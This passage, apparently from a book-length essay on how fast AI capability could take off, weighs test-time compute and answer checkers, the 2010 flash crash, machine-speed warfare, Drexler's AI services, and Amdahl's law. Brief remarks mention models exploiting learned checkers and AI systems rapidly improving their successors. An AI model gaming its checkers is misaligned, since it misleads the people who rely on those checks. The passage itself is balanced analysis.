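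Agents that work through many steps also reach a plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the largest budget at which extra steps still bring a statistically reliable gain. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the plateau was a context of about 112,000 tokens.

GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, shows the same diminishing gains in the timings from the previous section. Going from low to medium effort roughly doubled its time per task and added 9 points to its score, while going from medium to maximum nearly tripled the time and added only 5. Astra was still improving at its highest setting, but if a faster chip let it run at maximum effort in the time it now needs for medium, the user would gain only those 5 points.

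### Recognising a right answer

Repeated attempts can do much better than this, under one condition. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem, and that its attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

Repeated attempts turn a model that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds, provided that something can pick out the right answer from about 95 wrong ones. Otherwise, choosing an answer at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

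Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. When the chance of success per attempt is $p$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

No number of attempts can raise the system's accuracy above that share. For $p=5\%$, the system's chance of submitting a correct answer is:

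| Attempts | Perfect checker | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 27% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% | 34% | 5% |

If a checker rejects nine wrong answers out of ten, the system is still wrong about two times in three, because correct answers are so rare that most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. Beyond 100 attempts, a tenfold increase in speed would not make the system more accurate, but cutting the share of wrong answers the checker accepts from 10% to 1% would more than double its accuracy.

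Some systems have no checker and instead take a vote among their attempts. This works if the correct answer is the most common one, for instance because the mistakes are all different. But suppose that 5% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one. The wrong answer would probably win the vote, and adding more attempts would make that more likely.

The 5% chance also has to apply to the problem at hand. A model that scores 5% on a test might have a 5% chance on every question, or it might always solve one question in twenty and never solve the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts at each question would leave its score at 5%. If the model had no chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on each of the others, 100 attempts with perfect checking would raise its score from 5% to about 50%, and more attempts could not raise it above 50%. As in the dog problem, repetition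 helps only if each attempt has some chance of success.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much systems lose between finding an answer and recognising it. They gave 100 programming problems to each of five inexpensive models, for 500 cases in all. Each problem came with a few sample tests, and hidden tests decided whether a program was correct. The models wrote three programs per problem, and the researchers tried different ways of choosing among them:

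| What the system submitted | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 419 |
| The program that the same model judged best | 376 |
| The same, but the first program written if the judge named none | 437 |
| The program that passed the most sample tests | 453 |
| At least one of the three programs was correct | 457 |

Making three attempts and having a model judge pick one did worse than making a single attempt. Most of the shortfall arose because the judge often ran out of its allowance or returned no usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions. Even with this fallback, the judge chose less well than the sample tests. In the 98 cases with both right and wrong programs to choose from, the sample tests led to a correct submission 94 times, against 78 for the judge. The sample tests also took less compute. Overall, they produced a correct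 submission in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one attempt was right, so a better checker could add at most four more. Any further improvement would require the models to write a correct program where all three attempts had failed.

The same group found smaller gains in competition mathematics, which offers no sample tests. Judging with the fallback gave 186 correct answers in 292 cases and voting gave 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Qwen3-Next, found the right answer to 38 of 60 problems in at least one of its three attempts, but for eight of those it submitted a wrong answer instead. That left 30 correct, one fewer than when it answered once.

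Models can also try to check themselves by revising their work. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

A model that repairs 10% of its errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers gains 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy, loses 2 points if it starts at 80%, and breaks even at 67%. At the same repair rate, a more accurate model has to spoil a smaller share of its correct answers to benefit from revising them. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its own progress after every two steps of office-style tasks in simulated apps, the number of tasks it completed fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. Yang and colleagues' survey of earlier work reports that self-correction without outside feedback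 rarely improves reasoning, while feedback from tools or the environment helps more.

Checkers have faults too. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists language-model judges that reward certain trigger words, rule-based checkers that reject correct answers, and learned checkers that models can exploit. Hariri and colleagues add that judges can favour an answer for its length or its place in the list. These faults matter more for a fast system that makes many attempts and submits the one that scores highest, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that the checker overrates. Accuracy can then fall as the number of attempts rises, even though the pool contains more correct answers.

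### When speed buys quality

If extra thinking could substitute for quality, a weaker model given enough of it should match a stronger one. Yang and colleagues tested this against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each question once. In mathematics, giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three attempts and a judge raised its score from 46 to 52 out of 60, at about 18 cents per problem at the provider's peak prices. Opus got 57 right for about 10 cents per problem. The best result from any of the cheaper models was 82 out of 160 on the app tasks, where Opus got 148, and 3 out of 30 on a set of difficult command-line tasks, where Opus got 13. Programming was the exception, but only because Flash solved 99 of the 100 problems on its first attempt, so it didn't need extra attempts.

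These results show where to expect gains from more effort, but not what a much larger multiple would do, because three or four times the effort is small compared with the thousandfold speeds in the argument. Earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that a smaller model with more compute can match a larger one on problems the smaller model already solves fairly often. By contrast, an agent's actions in the app and command-line tasks change its surroundings, so it can't simply discard a bad attempt and try again, and some of the models failed before they had even carried out a plan.

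Speed improves quality when the system is already capable of finding the right answer, the information it needs is available, and its answers can be checked quickly and reliably. Programming against good tests meets all these conditions, and so do mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. In such work, a system that succeeds one time in twenty can become dependable simply by running faster, since it can make more attempts in the same time. Without a reliable check, it will make the same kinds of mistakes sooner and in greater numbers. Extra speed also won't help if the system can't come up with the necessary idea, just as running a dog's mind faster, in Vinge's example, wouldn't give it human insight.

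AI research includes both kinds of work. A system speeding up a piece of code can test each version in moments and keep the best, so nearly all of its thinking speed is useful. A proposal for training more capable models is harder to judge. The model that proposed it can generate long arguments for it, but that kind of self-assessment did poorly in the experiments above. The reliable check is usually to train a model and measure the result, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish.

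## Comparing with fast systems of limited scope

io9's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind* describes a trading chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. According to the same article, a person needs at least a second to recognise a danger and react to it, so the chip is more than a million times as fast. Vinge's imaginary prisoner has about the same speed advantage over his captors, but the chip can only prepare trades. Such systems, which stock markets have depended on since the mid-2000s, are the best-documented case of machines that are faster than people but have no general capability.

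### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of the executive summary.

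The market was already weak that day because of the Greek debt crisis. Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion early that morning, so a large sale would move the price further than usual.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. In an earlier sale of this size, it had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time, it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

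The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. Higher volume made the mutual fund's program sell faster, even though it didn't mean more people wanted to own the contracts. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no more final buyers than before.

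The E-Mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the equivalent shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level, and the E-Mini's price dropped another 1.7%.

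At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and some buyers returned. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so more than half of its sales came after the worst of the fall.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out what was happening and consider whether the prices were errors. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and a significant number withdrew. Automatic sell orders kept arriving, and some shares sold for a penny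 and others for $100,000. These were placeholder prices that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which gave new offers time to accumulate. When individual firms paused their own programs, they removed buyers while the sell orders continued. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but barely enough for a person to notice that something is wrong, so human deliberation probably contributed little to the turn in the futures market. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after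 major news.

### Who caused the crash?

The regulators give the mutual fund's program a large role in their account, and their figures support that. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more E-Minis than they bought. The program accounted for about 35,000 of their sales, so without it their sales and purchases would have been roughly equal, if everyone else had behaved the same.

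Nanex, a market-data firm, disagreed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports Nanex's finding that the program had sold only to traders willing to pay its asking price. Nanex instead blamed delays in the data feeds and a flood of price quotes. CME Group, which owns the exchange, also defended the sale, calling it genuine hedging in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010). Kirilenko and his co-authors, who sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by type, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse.

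Five years later, CFTC (2015) announced a complaint against another suspect, the trader Navinder Sarao, for spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The agency alleged that his program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-Mini for over two hours before the sharp drop. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a related criminal case, and CFTC (2016) reported a court order finding that his actions had contributed to the extreme imbalance of orders that day.

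These explanations can be partly true at the same time, because each program affected the conditions in which the others traded. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* argues that nobody can deduce the collective outcome of a mixed system from the behaviour of its humans or its machines alone. The high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, as their owners intended, and the selling program followed its 9% rule. Testing either kind of program alone would not have revealed how they would behave together.

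### Crashes that last less than a second

The flash crash was slow compared with the events that the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues studied in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched American stock-market data from January 2006 to February 2011 for "ultrafast extreme events", which are crashes or spikes in which a share price moves in one direction at least ten times in a row and changes by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of them, about 14 per trading day. The number of events rose sharply as their duration fell below human response times.

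Johnson's group interpreted this as a transition from a market that people and machines shared to one in which only machines could act. They attribute the price jumps to crowding. Programs have little information to work with in a fraction of a second, so many use the same simple rule, such as betting that the last few price movements will continue, and then all buy or sell together.

A simplified calculation shows why crowding matters. Suppose that $N$ programs each buy or sell one share at random. Most orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is only about $\sqrt{N}$ shares, or 32 shares for 1,000 programs. Now suppose that the same programs fall into $G$ equal groups, and that all members of a group act alike. The typical imbalance becomes

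$$\frac{N}{G}\sqrt{G}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{G}}$$

With ten groups, the figure is 316 shares, ten times as many as before. The programs have become less diverse, as identical copies of one AI model would be, but no faster or smarter.

Golub and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation for the same kind of event. In their account, a badly drafted rule caused most of the crashes. They examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to "intermarket sweep orders". American rules generally stop an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one on offer elsewhere. A trader who uses a sweep order takes responsibility for this by sending orders to the other exchanges at the same time. But the rules protect only the best price at each exchange. Once the orders at those prices are filled, the rest of the sweep order can trade at worse and worse prices on one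 exchange, even if better ones remain on another. On October 7, 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of them sweeps, and then returned immediately to their earlier price.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) questioned whether the events needed fast traders in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*. In about 60% of the 5,529 events they found in 2007 and 2008, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person can send one large order like this, though only a program can send dozens of small ones in a fraction of a second. The number of other orders waiting to absorb a large order mattered more. In 2008, Goldman Sachs had 124 events and Apple had nine, because Apple's shares had offers at nearly every price while Goldman's had many gaps. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which left some doubt about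 the sequence of trades.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found similar results in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* using more precise records, accurate to a millisecond for 2014 and to a nanosecond for 2021. Across the years they compared, the largest single jump exceeded 0.5% in 40–62% of events. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell tended to widen before an event began, a sign that other traders had already withdrawn their orders. Henrichs and colleagues consider it unimportant whether a person or a program sends the order that triggers the jump, since either can cancel orders or place a large one. They don't rule out other mechanisms.

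The counts do not simply follow the spread of automation either. Braun and colleagues' data works out at about 5.8 events per company per year, over a period that included a financial crisis. The figure for the 100 stocks in the newer study was 5.3 in 2014 and 14.6 in 2021, but a third of the 2021 events fell on a single day, during a surge of buying by traders who had to close their bets against certain shares. The comparison is also rough because the studies covered different stocks.

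Johnson told io9 that the rise in such events before the 2008 financial crash strongly suggested that the two were connected. The crisis may instead have caused the rise, since Braun and colleagues saw the number of events surge when the crisis broke out and large orders became more common. io9 itself speculates that competition among programs might produce an advanced artificial intelligence. Nothing in the study supports this, because the crashes in its model come from simple programs that behave alike.

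The critics have a strong case about what starts these events, but they do not show that people could intervene. The average event in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 milliseconds, so even if a person had placed the order that started the fall, nobody could have stopped it. When the stock exchange BATS offered its own shares to the public in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to a small fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares the same day.

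Markets therefore show that fast systems can take decisions away from people and do damage without being superintelligent, or even very intelligent. They provide far less evidence about takeoff. Companies have paid heavily for small gains in speed, including $300 million for a transatlantic cable that would save five milliseconds, but people designed the cable. A faster trading program may make more money, but it cannot lay cables, design chips or write a better trading program. Because it lacks what the previous section called a self-amplifying ability, its failure to set off an intelligence explosion is little evidence about whether a fast system that could do AI research would set one off.

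### War at machine speed

Military writers have taken the idea that markets can become too fast for people and applied it to the battlefield. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reports that some thinkers in China's armed forces expect a "singularity", by which they mean the point where human cognition can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. The word comes from the debate about superintelligence, but the claim is much more limited. Kania specifies that "AI" in her report means narrow AI, such as image recognition and robotic swarms. People lose control in this scenario only because events move too quickly for them, without any system becoming more intelligent.

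The American counterpart is "hyperwar", a term from a 2017 article by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who runs an AI company. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their picture of swarms of autonomous weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, making decisions in real time without people. Elsewhere, Husain and Allen predict that people will make very few of the decisions in most of the processes of war. Military planners often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to NSI's summary of a talk the two men gave in 2021, hyperwar could reduce the time for one loop to nearly zero.

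That is plausible for an attack on a computer network. Elsewhere, the last step in the loop is physical, so the war would still take time even though near-zero time is realistic for the decision. A drone that needs ten minutes to reach its target still needs ten minutes after its software has decided where to go.

The worry is that each side may feel forced to remove people from decisions. If one army's officers take five minutes to approve a strike and the other army's software takes a second, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. Both sides might therefore hand decisions to software even if they would prefer to keep officers in charge. Kania thinks that China's armed forces probably worry about control too, but could be less reluctant than the American military to remove people from decisions. War also has no equivalent of the Chicago exchange, which could halt trading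 for everyone at once.

Reports from actual wars describe something more modest. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study of Ukraine's autonomous weapons for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found partial autonomy but no fully autonomous warfare. Typically, a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last part of its flight, keeping it on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar reported that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Most of that benefit comes from accuracy and resistance to jamming, and little from deciding faster than an officer could.

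### Many services instead of one mind

Trading programs and guided drones are narrow because their designers wanted them for one job. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that AI as a whole could develop this way and still become extremely powerful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a task of limited scope, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, using limited resources and time. A translation service could be far better than any human translator without having plans of its own or any knowledge of circuit design.

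Drexler observed that people use "intelligence" both for the ability to learn and for competence at a task. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two abilities go together in people, but AI developers can separate them. One system can do the learning during development, and users can receive a product that performs its task without learning anything new.

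AI services become comprehensive when they include services that develop new ones. Suppose an engineer wants a better system for reading X-rays. One AI service searches for suitable designs, another prepares the training data, a third trains the candidates and a fourth tests them for errors. People choose the goal and decide whether to release the product. A better training service then improves both the next X-ray system and the next version of the design service. AI is improving AI here, but no single system is rewriting itself, because the improvement is spread across many tools and the people who use them.

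This account limits the scope of each system, but not the speed of progress or the level that all the systems reach together. Drexler argued that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. If separate services can carry out every step of AI research, together they can run the whole process at machine speed, even though none can do more than one step. A collection of game-playing programs such as Deep Blue couldn't do this. Someone who accepts Drexler's account has a reason to doubt that a single superhuman agent will emerge and pursue its own goals, but not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

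The main objection to the account is that developers went on to build general agents, and that these sell. Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems which choose their own actions would be more useful than passive tools and would learn better, since they could decide what information to seek and which calculations to make. Today's leading products largely fit his prediction. A developer trains one large model on a very wide range of material, and customers use it to write programs, analyse documents and operate a desktop computer. They don't have to find, buy and connect a separate service for each task, and skills the model learned in one field often help in another.

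Part of Drexler's picture survives in how people organise such agents. For the Bun port, Sumner gave copies of one general model separate jobs, such as translating files or reviewing code. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapts his proposal to language models, with some models suggesting plans, others criticising them, and people making the important choices. Like the narrow services Drexler first proposed, a dedicated translation system can only translate. But a copy of Claude told to translate a file could also do many other things, so its operator has to enforce the limit through instructions, permissions and supervision, and can remove it if it becomes inconvenient.

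### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable and change society as much as electricity did. They expect this to take decades, because a new method affects the world only after companies turn it into products, users adopt the products, and organisations change how they work to benefit from them. Researchers can invent methods very quickly without making these later steps much faster.

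Their historical model is electric power. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, and retrained and reorganised their workers. That took decades, and better motors would not have shortened it by much.

Caution slows adoption too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions only confirmed what the doctor already suspected. Hospitals need time to discover such faults, however quickly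 the program runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence would achieve much in some fields. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the evidence available a month before each of many elections gives the favourite a 70% chance of winning, and no further analysis can improve on that estimate. The best possible forecaster would then pick the winner 70% of the time. If a good human forecaster manages 66%, more intelligence could add at most four percentage points. A game like chess leaves far more room for improvement, because the players can see everything on the board.

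Narayanan and Kapoor made their sceptical position more precise in November 2025, in a joint statement with some of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning roughly a system that could do nearly everything people can do, including adapting to new work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad. So they mainly disagree about whether strong AGI is near, and much less about what would follow.

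The best argument against relying on slow adoption is that adoption may hardly matter inside an AI laboratory. A hospital has to get approval, train staff and protect patients, but a laboratory that has built a better programming agent can give it to its own engineers the same day. They know how to use it, can tolerate many errors, and don't have to persuade an outside customer. The Bun port, for example, relied on an unreleased model and still reached an Anthropic product within 45 days, though most research is harder to check than a port.

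Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that developers also need to learn from the outside world. A laboratory cannot find out how an AI doctor performs without involving patients. But some AI research needs no such evidence. If an agent proposes a way to train the same model with half the computing power, the laboratory can test the proposal on its own machines. The test still uses time and chips, which may become a bottleneck, but it does not require anyone outside the laboratory to adopt the method first. The limit on forecasting elections also does not apply, because improving training efficiency does not require predicting chance events.

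The two sides may also be measuring different things. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, suggests measuring takeoff by how fast physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. Its author suspects that most people who worry little about extreme risks from AI expect it to speed up this research only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down. On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI systems improve one another and become vastly superhuman within months, and physical technology barely changes until then. So hospitals could still be deciding whether to buy last year's model while a laboratory was using a far more capable one to design its successor.

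## Finding the steps that fast thinking does not shorten

A research project takes as long as its thinking and waiting combined, so further speedups in thinking save less time as waiting makes up more of the total. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a first estimate of how much a fast AI system would speed up a whole project.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends 90 days of a 100-day project thinking (which here includes reading, planning and writing code) and 10 days waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast needs 0.9 days for the thinking but still waits 10 days for the experiments. It finishes in 10.9 days, about 9.2 times as fast as the researcher.

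In general, let $p$ be the share of the original time that goes to thinking, and $s$ the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the original project takes one unit of time, the waiting still takes $1-p$, and the thinking now takes $p/s$. The speedup of the whole project is the old duration divided by the new one:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967.

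| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking can at most double its speed. When $p$, the share of the project that is sped up, is close to 1, small differences in it matter a great deal. Speeding up 99% of a project tenfold shortens it as much as speeding up 90% of it a hundredfold.

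People can easily overestimate $p$ because they schedule waits outside working hours. A researcher might work for eight hours, start a 12-hour experiment in the evening and read the result the next morning. Thinking takes up all of the project's working hours, but if it shrank to five minutes, each round would still take just over 12 hours instead of 24, so the project would go only about twice as fast. $p$ should therefore be measured in clock time along the chain of steps that depend on one another.

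The same correction changes Yudkowsky's series, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one, then six months. Suppose 10% of the first two years is waiting that faster researchers cannot shorten. The first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes 1.1 and the one after that 0.65. Ten doublings take 5.6 years instead of four. More importantly, the series no longer reaches infinity on a fixed date, because every doubling takes at least 0.2 years. Growth becomes exponential, and computing speed multiplies by 32 every year. But if half of the first two years is waiting, the doubling time never falls below a year, and progress is at most twice as fast as it was with human engineers.

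A fast system can also work on other projects while it waits. Like running extra copies, this gets more projects done in the same time, but it doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. It helps little if each project has to build on the one before it.

### Hanson's challenge to Vinge

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated a historical version of this problem while discussing Vinge's ideas on the Extropians email list. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the work get faster, and he saw two difficulties with this. Over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, progress accelerated greatly even though the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

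Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that many things affect progress and that computers might matter only beyond a threshold. Scientists get little use from a primitive simulation, but a large and realistic one could replace much of their trial and error. He thought the world's computers might still have too little power to make a difference, but that within a few decades their combined power could overtake that of all human brains, and later exceed it millions of times over. If the machines' problem-solving methods were as good as ours, he thought it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that, even so, computing power would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

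Amdahl's law helps explain why Hanson's history does not settle the matter. Twentieth-century computers sped up calculation, which was only one part of research. If calculation took 5% of a project's time, making it a million times faster would make the project only about 5% faster. An AI system that could also form hypotheses, write the programs and interpret the results would speed up a larger share of the work, and the twentieth century offers little evidence about that case.

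Finney also expected laboratories to produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this was nothing new. He wrote that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been a limiting factor.

Vinge left the question of speed open in his reply. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Asked to bet, he put a very hard takeoff first. His second bet was that there would be no singularity because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the pace of change but would not elaborate on or defend them.

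Hanson then questioned Yudkowsky's series, since he doubted that twice as many computer researchers would improve hardware in half the time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for that loop to be explosive rather than exponential. The series does grow exponentially if every round includes a fixed delay.

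### Thinkism and a reply

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called thinkism. He objected to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how to design artificial proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email, and two days later has the parts for a machine that builds better machines. Kelly expected little to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

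Kelly argued that science needs data, and collecting data takes time. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Cells have a slow metabolism, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than the processes they imitate, but somebody has to test them against the real processes, which takes as long as those processes do. Kelly did expect AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. His argument is against instant results, so it is strongest against takeoffs that last hours or days.

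The blog post *Think Twice* (2013) answered that experiments need not take as long as they take humans. A smarter researcher could run them faster, make them smaller, do many in parallel and choose better ones. The post describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A smarter researcher might also learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to find out. Sometimes only an idea is missing. According to the post, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783.

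Testing 1,536 compounds together saves the chemist from testing them one by one, but it does not speed up any single reaction. Choosing better experiments shortens the total wait if it cuts the number of rounds. The balloon example supports the claim that better thinking would have been enough in at least one case, but it does not show how many such cases remain. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when, by the writer's intuition, innovation ran perhaps three or four times as fast as before. But wartime governments spent heavily on equipment as well as on scientists.

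### Amodei's list of limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to quantify a position between Kelly's and that of his critics. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks how much such a system would gain from still more intelligence. He suggests that intelligence needs other inputs to be useful, just as an air force needs planes as well as pilots.

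He lists five things that might hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed, as cells, animals and hardware do.
- The data may not exist, as in particle physics, where several theories fit the few measurements available.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts.
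- Physics sets limits that nobody can break.

Amodei guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

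Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one. These views can be consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate, if there is a fixed delay before progress speeds up. If any important advance needs five successive rounds of experiments, each lasting a year, then no amount of thinking would produce it within a year, but thousands of advances could arrive together after five. For a takeoff meant to finish within a year, such a delay would matter more than the average speed over a decade.

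Many of these limits also weaken with time. Intelligence could help develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or build the bigger accelerator that physicists lack. Amodei expects it to "route around" the other factors gradually without ever removing them completely. Readers on the forum LessWrong thought his essay was still too cautious. One asked how anybody could be confident that more intellectual work than civilisation has ever spent on any topic would find no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Another suggested that humanlike robots alone might speed up real experiments at least tenfold.

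The essay is also weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably be used to create more powerful AI and will continue to get smarter quickly. He mainly describes limits on what that intelligence can achieve outside AI.

### When only the tests take time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes the argument to its extreme with a model in which thinking takes no time at all. A researcher has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one by one. Every test costs the same, whoever runs it. Intelligence, which Luuk writes as $\beta$, is the probability of picking the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time, the researcher picks at random. If $h$ is the share of hypotheses in the pool that would lead to progress, the chance that the next test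 is a useful one is

$$\pi=\beta+(1-\beta)\,h$$

A more intelligent researcher reaches the next success sooner by the ratio of the two chances:

$$M=\frac{\beta_{\text{high}}+(1-\beta_{\text{high}})\,h}{\beta_{\text{low}}+(1-\beta_{\text{low}})\,h}$$

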